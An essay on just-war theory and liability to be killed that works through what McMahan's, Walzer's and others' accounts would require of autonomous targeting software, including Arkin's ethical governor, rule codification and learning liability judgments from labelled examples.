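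In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Lazar (2010) reviews McMahan's book *Killing in War* (2009) and asks how responsible a person must be to be liable to death. He agrees that McMahan has refuted combatant equality but doubts that McMahan's replacement for it works.

If the bar for liability is high, many soldiers who fight unjust wars are not liable, some because they contribute very little. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only about ten principal armaments and 60 to 80 aircraft. S.L.A. Marshall, a US general, claimed that only 15 to 25% of the Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons in the Second World War did so, though critics dispute his methods. Other soldiers have good excuses, such as the Iraqi conscripts who faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf wars. No army knows nearly enough about each enemy soldier to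 tell who is liable, so even soldiers with a just cause would kill many people who are not. Lazar concludes that if the bar is this high, we should be pacifists in practice, even if a just war is possible in theory.

If instead slight responsibility is enough, the soldiers are liable, but so are civilians who voted for the government, paid taxes or taught mathematics to a future gunner. Lazar imagines a country that can defeat an aggressor in a conventional war and lose 20,000 lives on its own side, or win without losses by destroying the aggressor's political and economic institutions, which will kill 72,000 adult civilians and 18,000 children. If the adults are liable and their deaths don't count, the defenders need only compare the children's 18,000 deaths with their own side's 20,000, and they should attack the civilians.

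McMahan has since given up one premise of this example. *Killing in War* excluded harm to liable people from every proportionality calculation. In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, McMahan (2011) calls this a mistake, because such harm does count in narrow proportionality. He had already argued in 2004 that killing civilians for their slight responsibility would nearly always be disproportionate and would do little to end the war. He also thought that soldiers may presume that enemy soldiers are responsible, but should presume that civilians are innocent, since they can seldom find out which civilians are responsible.

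Lazar calls this a double standard, since a conscript who is no more responsible than a taxpayer should have the same protection. McMahan would give conscripts some of this protection. He says that the allies in the first Gulf War should have taken greater risks to spare Iraqi conscripts than to spare the more committed Republican Guard, for example by trying to take the conscripts prisoner. Lazar replies that taking such risks leads to more deaths. If ten soldiers each accept a 30% chance of being killed, about three will die, and they are not liable at all.

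An AI system that could work out how responsible each person is would help with the first half of the dilemma, because it could spare the reluctant conscript. But it could also single out the newspaper columnist who campaigned for the war. McMahan protects civilians partly because soldiers can't tell who is responsible, and the system would weaken that reason. This would make the second half of the dilemma worse, unless narrow proportionality protects the columnist.

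Another solution is to judge soldiers by their role. Barry and Christie describe Saba Bazargan's proposal that an ineffective soldier is liable as an accomplice because he intends to fill a role designed to contribute to the war. Taxpayers have no such role, and Bazargan exempts ineffective soldiers whom the state conscripted under severe duress. A machine could identify roles more easily than degrees of responsibility. But Barry and Christie object that an ineffective irregular fighter with no formal role would escape liability, even though he pursues the same unjust cause. Helen Frowe adds that people who pose an unjust threat should not get to decide among themselves which of them is liable.

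### Attempts to rescue equality

Yitzhak Benbaji defends this equality as a fair bargain. On McMahan's reading, he argues that states need obedient armies to deter and defeat aggressors, so a rule that lets soldiers on both sides obey orders benefits everyone. On this account, people who become soldiers accept the rule and waive their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers. Benbaji compares them to boxers, who give up their claim not to be hit when they enter the ring.

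McMahan's main objection is that soldiers may have accepted only a gap in their legal protection. Supporting a law that leaves some moral rights unprotected can be sensible, but it doesn't remove those rights. The bargain also implies, strangely, that aggressors who invade Nicaragua do nothing wrong when they kill members of its army, but aggressors who invade Costa Rica, which has no army, act wrongly every time they kill a citizen who has taken up arms. Barry and Christie also doubt the comparison with boxing, because boxers sign waivers, whereas many soldiers serve under duress. A soldier defending his country is more like a man who was having a picnic in the ring with his family when somebody attacked them.

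Skerker, in *The Moral Status of Combatants*, bases the traditional view on everyone's duty to support just institutions. He holds that collective military violence differs morally from a collection of individually unjustified acts. McMahan had conceded that an earlier argument from institutional duties has force. An official may sometimes have to enforce a law she thinks unjust, because the legal system could not survive if officials enforced only the laws they liked. But she may not execute someone she knows to be innocent, and McMahan thinks fighting in an unjust war is closer to the execution. The duty also lapses if the institution is unjust, so it may not justify fighting by a dictator's conscripts.

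Barry and Christie defend a more limited equality. They think soldiers on opposite sides sometimes have the same moral status, because soldiers who are not to blame for fighting are not liable even if their cause is unjust. They use a New York legal case from 1962, in which a man named Young saw two middle-aged men struggling with a youth and went to help the youth. The men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them broke a leg. Young acted admirably on the evidence he had, and it seems odd that this should make him liable to harm. They suggest an indoctrinated North Korean soldier might be in a similar position.

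Jonathan Quong's example of the Duped Soldiers counts against this view. A totalitarian regime convinces some young soldiers that a village is a terrorist camp. They are about to shell it, and peacekeepers can save the villagers only by killing the soldiers. If the soldiers are not liable, it is hard to see why the peacekeepers should take the villagers' side. Barry and Christie answer that the peacekeepers may still kill some innocent people to save a larger number. They also argue that any soldier should realise that destroying a whole village is wrong, and that the case seems less clear if the victims are soldiers too. These replies are reasonable, but the appeal to numbers would require the peacekeepers to stand by if the soldiers outnumbered the villagers. Anyone who holds the view also accepts the high bar in Lazar's dilemma, and so has to explain how a just army could fight when it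 can't tell which of its enemies are to blame.

### What each view would ask of a machine

Suppose that the defenders have a drone above the conscript's barracks, and that its software must determine whether they may kill him.

On Walzer's view, the software must establish that the conscript belongs to the enemy's armed forces and is not protected by surrender or injury. If so, he is a legitimate target, whatever his age, his beliefs and the penalty for desertion. The invaders could use the same program, and it would also class sleeping defenders as legitimate targets. Benbaji's argument gives the same result if the conscript has accepted the role of a soldier, but it is doubtful that someone facing execution has freely accepted that role.

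On McMahan's view, the software must first judge whether the defenders' war is just. It would have to keep checking, because he thinks that a war's aims can change and that each act of war, as well as the whole war, needs a just cause. It must then judge how responsible the conscript is. He is liable because he is a moral agent who chose to serve, though under pressure. His ignorance and fear reduce his responsibility, so the defenders should accept some extra risk to spare him, perhaps by surrounding the barracks and calling on the men inside to surrender. If there is no acceptable way to spare him, they may bomb the barracks. He may not shoot at the defenders even to save his life, since he could surrender instead. If the invaders ran the same software and it worked correctly, it would find almost no legitimate targets for them.

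A designer could simplify the task by building in McMahan's presumptions that enemy soldiers are responsible and civilians are not. The defenders' program would then pick out almost exactly the same people as a program based on Walzer's view. The main difference would be that the defenders' program relies on the premise that its owner's war is just.

Barry and Christie's view requires the software to judge what the conscript could reasonably have believed. He is not liable if he had no means of learning the truth and would have been right to fight had the official story been true. A soldier in the next bunk who read the foreign press and volunteered for the pay may well be liable. A drone would detect two sleeping soldiers, and even if it could tell which one was liable, the defenders might be permitted to kill the innocent one to save a larger number of people. To determine whether they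 were, the software would have to predict how many lives his death would save.

### The interested judge

Armies commission targeting software, and an army that believes in its cause will want the software to assume that the cause is just. But the army's belief is poor evidence of that. McMahan observes that comparatively few people who fought in unjust wars thought their war was unjust. People tend to trust their own country, and a government that wants an unjust war has a strong incentive to persuade them that it is just. In *Laws of War*, McMahan adds that most soldiers who do suspect their war is unjust are more likely to insist that it is just and fight anyway than to admit that it is not.

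A simple model shows the effect on a machine. Let *J* be 1 if the side using the system is fighting a just war, and 0 otherwise. Let *r(p)* be person *p*'s responsibility for the threat that this side faces, and let *t* be the responsibility needed for liability to death. The system selects *p* if *J* = 1 and *r(p)* ≥ *t*. Both sides will enter *J* = 1. If McMahan is right that wars are rarely just on both sides, at least one side will usually be wrong, and nearly everyone its system selects will be a false positive. An unjust invader's system could recognise enemy soldiers with 99% accuracy and still be wrong about the liability of almost all of them. Better sensors would not correct this error. Testing would probably not reveal it either, because the officers who label the test cases also assume that their side's war is just.

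Self-interest can also distort the other terms. An army may excuse its own conscripts more readily than the enemy's, which raises *r(p)* for the people it wants to attack. The army also chooses *t*, and a low value would let it attack many civilians.

The designers could instead have the system work out *J* itself. But Lazar points out that leaders can secretly provoke an attack, pursue improper aims or ignore alternatives to war, and the system would depend on those leaders for much of its information. If it still concluded that their war was unjust, it would stop supplying targets, and they could override it. Human soldiers usually share their government's premise too, but unlike a program in which *J* is fixed at 1, they can come to doubt it and refuse to fight. McMahan hopes that more of them will.

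McMahan's remedy is an impartial international court that would rule on whether wars are just, preferably before they begin or while they are in progress. A machine could take its value of *J* from such a court. No such court exists, and a state that lost its case might ignore the ruling. *When war isn't self-defense*, which defends the traditional view, says a defining feature of war is that no authority is strong enough to settle the conflict.

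### Keeping equality in law

Until there is such a court, McMahan wants the law to treat both sides alike, though he thinks morality does not. Soldiers on the unjust side will claim any permission the law gives to the just. If the law allowed just soldiers to attack the few civilians who are liable, unjust soldiers would attack civilians too, probably more often. Punishing soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war would also be disastrous, because no court could give a whole army fair trials, the victors would take revenge in the name of justice, and soldiers who feared punishment would be slower to surrender. *When war isn't self-defense* objects that the point about surrender would equally excuse a mass murderer who might otherwise keep killing. This shows the surrender argument is weak by itself, but McMahan's other two reasons don't apply to ordinary murderers, whom courts can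 try one at a time.

The compromise helps targeting software because a program that applies neutral rules doesn't need *J* to decide who is a combatant. Outsiders can check its answers by the same standard on both sides, and an aggressor can't use it to claim a special right to attack civilians. Lazar, too, thinks the pragmatic case for equality is sufficient, because soldiers who wrongly believe their cause is just would ignore any restriction meant only for the unjust side.

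But the program still relies on its own side's view of the war when it weighs harm to civilians. The law requires comparing the expected harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". McMahan argues that nobody can decide how many civilian deaths a given advantage is worth without some idea of the value of victory. Each side will assume that its own victory is good, and this assumption will shape a numerical setting that looks purely technical. The invaders' setting will therefore permit civilian deaths that no good can justify.

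The compromise also doesn't change whether soldiers should fight. If the invaders' program classes the sleeping defenders as lawful targets, it is correct about the law, but killing them still violates their rights. McMahan accepts that neutral law permits serious wrongs because he thinks any alternative would at present lead to more of them. He relies on individual conscience to prevent some of the wrongs that the law can't, and asks soldiers to refuse to fight unless they can be confident that their war is just. A government that replaced soldiers who doubt their war is just with machines that follow the law would remove that check without breaking any rule of war.

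Walzer objects to separating law from morality because he thinks people accept limits in war only if the limits match their sense of what is right. McMahan admits that soldiers might have to believe that the legal rules are the true morality of war, and that he doesn't know what to say about this. Software can apply a rule without believing that it is just, so its designers can have it report that the conscript is a lawful target and leave open whether he is morally liable.

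## Writing the judgment down as rules

A program can apply McMahan's criterion of responsibility for an unjust threat only after someone turns it into steps. Tadros finds four conditions for liability in McMahan's book *Killing in War*: the threat would wrongfully harm someone, the person is responsible for creating it, killing him is necessary to avert it, and killing him is proportionate. Adding McMahan's tests of foreseeability and objective justification gives a procedure for deciding whether person *p* is liable to harm *h* in defence of victim *v*. Each question in the procedure has a note on whether a machine could observe the answer, could infer it from evidence, or would have to make a moral judgment.

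1. Will *v* suffer harm unless someone intervenes? (Sometimes observable, otherwise inferable.)
2. Has *v* consented to the harm? (Inferable.)
3. Is *v* liable to the harm? (Moral judgment.)
4. Did something *p* did help to cause the threat, in a way that can make him responsible for it? (The causing is inferable; whether the link is of the right kind is a moral judgment.)
5. Was *p* a responsible agent who acted voluntarily? (Partly inferable; how much pressure or confusion removes responsibility is a moral judgment.)
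6. Do people know that this type of action puts others at risk, or should *p* have foreseen a risk? (What he knew is inferable; what he should have foreseen is a moral judgment.)
7. Would the action still have a justification if *p* knew all the facts? (Moral judgment.)
8. Would a less harmful option avert the threat acceptably well? (The prediction is inferable; comparing harms to different people is a moral judgment.)
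9. Is *h* proportionate to the threat and to *p*'s degree of responsibility? (Moral judgment.)

*p* is liable only if the answer is yes to questions 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 and no to the rest. A sensor alone could answer only the first, and only in simple cases such as a raised knife. Seven of the nine involve a moral judgment.

### Where the procedure stops

To answer question 3, the program has to run the whole procedure again on *v*, which means asking whether the people *v* threatens are liable. In a knife fight between A and B, this leads straight back to A. Let *L*(A) be 1 if A is liable and 0 if he is not. If the other conditions hold for both men, each is liable exactly when his opponent isn't:

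*L*(A) = 1 − *L*(B) and *L*(B) = 1 − *L*(A)

These equations have two solutions in ones and zeros, one where only A is liable and one where only B is. Nothing in the equations favours either solution. People usually break the tie by asking who attacked first, and a program could do the same by checking each man's status just before he drew his knife. If A drew on B while B was threatening nobody, A's threat was unjust and B's threat in response was not.

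But then the program needs a rule for when a threat begins. McMahan leaves open whether a person who intends to kill an innocent person in the future is already liable, and whether it matters that he is preparing to do it. Two states that have raided each other for 30 years will each say the threat began with a different raid.

Question 4 has no agreed answer either, and counting the links in the causal chain doesn't settle it. The official who supplied legal arguments for torture and the murderer's mother are both several links away from the victim, yet McMahan holds only the official responsible. He doesn't try to determine which kinds of causal connection count. Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that a person can be liable without causing the threat. If that is right, the program should omit question 4. There is no agreed threshold for the risk in question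 6 either, so a programmer would have to invent one.

Question 7 is hard to answer because it calls for complete knowledge of the facts and a moral verdict on them, but the procedure needs it to distinguish soldiers fighting a just war from their opponents. In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan reports Uwe Steinhoff's objection that soldiers fighting a just war also threaten innocent people with wrongful harm, for instance when they bomb a target near houses. Without question 7, the procedure would make these soldiers liable too, which would bring back the combatant equality that McMahan rejects.

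The criterion may still be correct despite these gaps. A person applying it fills them case by case, but a programmer has to fill them in advance, and that choice then governs every case the machine is used in.

### The legal rules

The law of war's categories rely more on what soldiers can see. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States signed without ratifying and Israel never signed. The rule of distinction still binds both countries as customary law, but a designer can't assume that every army accepts the Protocol's exact wording.

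| Legal question | What a machine might detect | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person a combatant? | A uniform or insignia | Whether someone without a uniform belongs to an armed group, and in what role |
| Is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | Someone aiming or firing a weapon | Whether keeping watch or carrying supplies counts, and when participation ends |
| Has the person surrendered? | Raised hands, a white flag, a rifle on the ground | Whether the gesture is clear, and whether he has stopped fighting |
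| Is the person incapacitated? | Wounds, lack of movement | Whether he can still defend himself |
| Is the person in the enemy's power? | Captivity | Whether it covers a free man who can't harm his enemy |
| Is there doubt whether the person is a civilian? | Low confidence in the classification | How much doubt is enough |

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks machines can already manage much of the middle column. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that, in a war between uniformed armies, a weapon needs to recognise enemy uniforms only about as well as a soldier would in the same situation. He also thinks surrender is easier to recognise than critics suppose, because the Protocol protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the weapon only has to detect an outward sign. Soldiers raise their hands, pilots waggle their wings, and some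 South Korean sentry guns can reportedly recognise several signs of surrender.

Incapacity is harder to write down as a rule, because the Protocol protects people whom the attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as incapacitated, and this depends on what the attacker can see. An infantryman in a trench may have to spare a wounded man whom a pilot overhead could lawfully strafe. A machine's correct output for the same man therefore varies with its distance and sensors. Wood denies that a poor sensor is an excuse, and argues that it restricts the missions on which a commander may use the weapon.

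Irregular wars are the hardest case, because it is often hard to see whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. A lookout or a man who phones in mortar strikes may be doing so, but from the air each looks like any other man standing on a roof. The word "direct" also raises again the problem of which causal links count. Nor can a camera detect whether someone has a continuous combat role in an organised armed group, and members with that role can lawfully be attacked at any time, even when they are doing nothing hostile.

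Wood suggests a cautious program that treats everyone of unknown status as a civilian until they use a weapon against soldiers or protected people. It would miss the lookout, which is an error on the safe side. Wood thinks it would also rarely select anyone the law protects, but he acknowledges that civilians in failed states and civil wars often have to carry arms. A shopkeeper who aims a rifle at a looter is aiming at a civilian, but he isn't taking part in the war. The program would need information about the cause of the dispute to distinguish him from a militiaman.

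Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, and a programmer can write that rule in a single line. However, the article gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, and the line has no effect unless the program registers doubt. If a classifier wrongly labels a farmer as a fighter with high confidence, it will not trigger the rule. The rule also covers only doubt about civilian status, so it doesn't apply when it is unclear whether a soldier is surrendering.

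### When a soldier facing a machine is out of the fight

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who have surrendered or are incapacitated, and also anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", provided that they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that this phrase will protect more soldiers as the machines they face become more powerful.

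Umbrello and Wood imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the First Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which can't damage a tank, and no radio to report the tanks' position. They haven't surrendered, but they can't affect the fighting, so Umbrello and Wood argue that the tankers must not attack them. If Coalition infantry were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis would face an even stronger force, but they could hurt the infantry, so the tankers would be permitted to fire.

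The same happens with an autonomous Reaper drone. On its way to attack an insurgent leader, it flies over a heavily armed company in the hills that cannot harm it, so it should arguably leave them alone. If the drone is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, it may attack the same men. Software that used only their weapons, clothing and posture would classify them the same way both times. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single method of determining who is out of the fight is adequate, even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to change the targeting rules as conditions change.

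The cases show only that facts about the enemy soldier are not enough to determine his status, which also depends on whom he can harm. But "spare anyone who can't harm our side or a third party" is still a rule, and a machine with good information about both sides could apply it. Even Umbrello and Wood accept that this is not technically impossible.

A programmer would have more trouble finding out whether the rule is correct. It seems to protect the crews on a train carrying tanks to a distant front, though everyone agrees that an enemy may bomb them. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct reply to this objection. They rely on a Red Cross commentary under which a defenceless adversary is out of the fight even if he has kept his weapons. In the 2026 article, Wood calls that position arguably incorrect. He argues that a soldier who is neither captive nor incapacitated can always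 choose to fight on, however hopeless his situation. By that standard, the tankers may apparently fire on the Iraqis. Wood has therefore supported two readings of the same phrase, and a weapon that followed the second would kill people whom the first protects.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building rules like these into a weapon. Before the robot used force, an "ethical governor" would check the action against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block it if it broke them. According to Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Arkin pointed to a US Army survey that found permissive attitudes to abuse and torture among soldiers returning from Iraq. He also argued that a robot would feel no anger or fear, might have better sensors, and needed only to break the law less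 often than soldiers do. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further and describes robots as potentially "unbiased engines of legal purpose".

The governor could enforce the rules only on the descriptions it received. If another component had labelled a farmer as a combatant, the governor, while working as designed, would have let the robot shoot him. The difficult judgments were therefore left to the components that assigned the labels. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* (Howard, 2023) supports Arkin's case but calls parts of the design already dated.

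Schieman adds that the rules are harder to follow than they look. The Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air, and what this demands depends almost entirely on how strictly "reasonable" is interpreted. A rule's meaning can also depend on the texts read alongside it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Under a US Army manual of 1956, this prohibits assassination and putting a price on an enemy's head, which nobody could derive from the sentence alone. Other rules conflict with each other. The red cross emblem protects medical vehicles so that the wounded can get care, but in counter-insurgency campaigns soldiers often had permission to fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be providing care, because their enemies also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.

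Schieman points out that soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, whereas a machine might break it because it doesn't understand it. Discipline can correct the soldier but not the machine. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they can read a treaty together with the manuals that interpret it, so nobody needs to reduce "treacherously" to a formula. But someone then has to check the model's interpretation.

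### Whether moral judgment can be codified

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to rule-following weapons on grounds that better drafting could not remove. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, reduces their first argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
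2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgment.

Several philosophers support the second premise. John McDowell held that even a very subtle code, applied mechanically, would sooner or later give answers that seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy argues that moral judgment doesn't rest on general principles at all. Others think that principles help only people who already have the judgment to use them. Purves and colleagues don't say what such judgment consists of, though they mention candidates such as consciousness and practical wisdom. They believe no programmed machine could ever have it.

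If written rules can't capture moral judgment, they can't do so for soldiers either, yet armies issue rules of engagement. Purves and colleagues could answer that a soldier brings judgment to the rules and can refuse to follow them when the result would be monstrous. This is a good answer, but the argument then shows only that rules need an interpreter, whether human or not, and it takes a further argument to show that a machine can't be one. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) holds more generally that a rule can't contain the criteria for its own application. Adding a definition doesn't help, because the definition needs interpreting too. For example, a machine told to make people happy, with happiness defined as smiling, might paralyse their faces into a grin.

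The first premise is more doubtful. Danaher objects that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of cases, without anyone stating them. A trained network is still a code in one sense, since it runs on a finite list of arithmetical instructions, but nobody could read those instructions and apply them as moral principles. If "codifiable" means that people could state the principles, the second premise is plausible and the first is false of machines that learn. If it means that some computation could reproduce the judgments, the first premise is plausible, but McDowell's remarks don't support the second. Purves and colleagues therefore need a further claim, which they take from Hubert Dreyfus, that no list of instructions can reproduce people's tacit knowledge. Language models count against that claim, because they write fluently in languages whose full rules nobody has written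 down.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base a proof on the fact that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running. They construct a situation in which a robot must choose between two actions. One is clearly better, but which one depends on whether a particular program will stop, so the robot provably can't work it out. They admit that the case is artificial. The proof also doesn't show that humans would do better, unless they can answer questions that no computation can.

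Even a sound argument against codifying morality would address only one source of error. A weapon can also get the facts wrong or carry out a good decision badly, and Purves and colleagues grant that machines might do better than soldiers at both. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that selects the wrong target 5% of the time. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to think that acting for the right reasons matters in itself, which is the second argument Purves and colleagues make.

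Learning from examples carries a risk that written rules don't. Schieman points out that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might never learn that it is always illegal to target civilians. It might learn a very similar rule, such as that targeting them is illegal other things being equal, and its builders could not be sure which rule it had learned. A written prohibition can limit what a learned system may do, but like Arkin's governor, it would still depend on something else to recognise civilians.

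### Whether the weapon has to distinguish at all

Wood's main argument would make much of this unnecessary. In a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that they would find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Wood replies that critics misread the principle of distinction, which imposes duties on people who attack, not on their equipment. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a civilian either. A missile that homes in on radar signals might hit a civilian radar station, so a commander has to know whether there is one nearby, but that risk doesn't make the missile illegal everywhere.

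Wood illustrates the point with an enemy headquarters in a city. It contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians, and he assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the commander may not use the bomb if these are the only two weapons and the army doesn't need the drone for another mission.

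One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks. The drone executes a process, and with either weapon the commander is attacking the headquarters. Some scholars and, according to Wood, the International Criminal Court would say that even the bomb breaches the principle of distinction if destroying the building inevitably kills the civilians. Wood rejects this view because it would reward armies that take human shields. His argument is convincing as a comparison of the two weapons, since anyone who accepts the bomb has little reason to forbid a drone that kills fewer of the same people.

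But it works because the commander has already identified the building as a military objective. Suppose he instead releases the drone over a district to kill any fighters it finds. His only targets are then the people the drone selects, and he doesn't know who they will be. The Protocol prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians. If only people attack, as Wood says, these duties stay with a commander who can't verify anything about the particular people the drone will shoot. He might be able to establish that every civilian has left the district, and Wood accepts that some weapons are safe to use only within limits of time and area. Sparrow (2016), a leading critic, also grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings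 is stronger than critics have usually admitted. But where fighters and civilians live side by side, a person or a machine still has to distinguish between them.

Wood's argument also concerns only the law. The cleaner in the headquarters has done nothing to make herself liable, and the drone's mistake about her mop doesn't change that. Killing her could be justified only as the lesser evil, and the commander has to make that case before he launches the drone.

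## Learning the judgment from human examples

Almost everyone learns when violence is justified by seeing examples rather than by studying a list of conditions. Children watch fights in the playground, hear adults argue about who started them, and get into trouble for hitting back too hard. Most adults can tell at once that the victim of a knife attack is permitted to break her attacker's arm, though few could state a criterion that also gives an acceptable answer about the careful driver. If people can learn this judgment from examples, perhaps a machine can too. Its designers would then not have to fill every gap in McMahan's criterion in advance, and the objection that nobody can write moral judgment down as a code would be much weaker.

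### How the training works

The simplest method uses labelled cases. People read descriptions of cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mark the person in each as liable or not liable, which gives the labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to make the average loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *p*θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the label that a person chose. A case adds about 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The formula has no term for threats, blame or responsibility, so the model learns whatever pattern lowers the loss.

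Preference training, which companies use for chatbots, starts from comparisons instead. A rater reads two answers to one question, such as whether the mistaken resident is liable, and picks the better one. A separate model learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Raters may like an answer because it is polite or confident, so the chatbot can learn those traits as well as the raters' moral judgments.

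Developers can also train a model on a written statement of principles. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its model Claude to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one method. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude write requests from imaginary users who needed help with a difficult problem. Claude then drafted an answer to each request and rewrote it using the relevant section, and the researchers trained a model on the results. The model still learns from examples, but the examples are based on a document rather than on the judgments of many labellers. An army could use this method with a statement of why a conscript's ignorance reduces his responsibility.

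### Two accounts, one score

Suppose a defence ministry collects 1,000 cases and labels them by McMahan's account. Most involve muggers, murderers and uninvolved passers-by, so the culpability account gives the same label in 980 of them. The other 20 involve people like the careful driver and the mistaken resident, who are liable on McMahan's account but not on the culpability account. A model that has learned the culpability account perfectly will score 98%, despite being wrong in every case where the accounts differ. A model that has learned McMahan's account but makes occasional mistakes could get the same score, and labellers make mistakes too, so the ministry might well dismiss the 20 errors as noise.

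The army then uses the model against conscripts. Of every 1,000 people it judges, 300 are blameless because they reasonably believe a false story about the war. Accuracy falls to 70%, though the model hasn't changed. The model judges these 300 people not liable, but McMahan would call them liable. If the ministry had used the culpability account for its labels and the model had learned McMahan's, the same 300 people would be false positives.

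Keeping some cases back for a test helps less than one might expect, because a test of 100 new cases from the same source would contain only two disputed cases on average, and about 13% of such tests would contain none. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, likens most evaluations to testing a fork-recognition network on a new fork of similar design, photographed from a familiar angle. That is hardly a new problem for the network, whereas a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table would be.

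The designers could add more cases on which the accounts disagree. Even 20 would distinguish two known accounts, because the accounts give opposite answers in every such case. But the designers have to know the rival accounts to write these cases, and somebody has to choose the labels, so they can't avoid the philosophical dispute. They may also miss a rival account. Thomson's account agrees with McMahan's about the driver and the resident, but not about the man falling from the cliff. Without a case involving a falling man, the ministry would not find out which of the two accounts its model had learned.

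### Whose labels

Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, tested whether the American public accepts combatant equality. They asked 750 adults to read one of five invented news stories about two countries, Eastland and Westria. In one story, Eastland invades without provocation and kills 500 soldiers at a Westrian base. In another, Westria invades first, and Eastland makes an identical assault on the base during its counterattack. According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019), 62.8% of those who read about the counterattack agreed that Eastland's soldiers had acted ethically, compared with 22% of those who read about the unprovoked invasion. With about 150 readers per story, each figure has a margin of error of roughly eight points, much smaller than the 40-point gap between them.

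Most respondents agreed with McMahan, who would label the two assaults differently, whereas a lawyer applying the law of war would label them alike. But 56.9% also favoured prison for the invading soldiers simply for taking part, and 40.6% favoured execution. McMahan thinks such punishment would be disastrous. When the story described the invaders as unwilling conscripts, 21.8% still supported executing them. Other readers were told that after capturing the base, Eastland's soldiers had executed unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers. Half of these readers were willing to let this go unpunished if Eastland's war was just, though none of the rival accounts of liability would make those children liable. A model trained on such labels could agree with McMahan about the assault on the base and still learn that soldiers with a just cause may do almost anything.

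The survey drew several replies. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) questions how valid and general the findings are. Walzer, in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), suspects that people would answer differently if the questions invited them to apply the golden rule, for instance to the treatment of prisoners. *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019) observes that few respondents seem to have considered what their answers would permit an enemy to do to captured Americans. If these critics are right, changing the questions on a labelling form would change the labels, and so the model trained on them.

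People's general principles can also conflict with their judgments of particular cases. Watkins and Goodwin (2019), in *A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war*, asked Americans about combatant equality both in general and in particular cases. According to Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?*, more than half endorsed the principle when the researchers explained it. Yet participants judged the same act, such as shooting an enemy who is running away from a firefight, to be much more defensible when a soldier on the just side did it. An AI system trained on their stated principles could therefore treat soldiers on both sides alike, while one trained on their judgments of cases would favour soldiers on the just side.

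The gap shrank when the researchers specified that the soldiers on both sides thought their own country was wrong to go to war. This fits McMahan's account poorly, because a soldier who knows that his war is wrong cannot claim ignorance as an excuse. But the gap may have narrowed partly because participants thought less of the just side's soldiers. Telling participants that a soldier was obeying orders made no difference.

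Lay judgments support other parts of the traditional view. In *The principle of discrimination*, Watkins and Laham ran two studies, with 300 and 229 Americans. Participants judged it more permissible for soldiers to kill than for civilians to kill, and more permissible to kill soldiers than to kill civilians. In *Not Just a War Theory*, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans are less willing to kill foreign civilians when the military gain is smaller, but are heavily biased towards protecting American soldiers when they weigh such harms. An army that hired its country's citizens as labellers would build this kind of bias into its model, even if its programmers had kept the army's view of the war out of the code.

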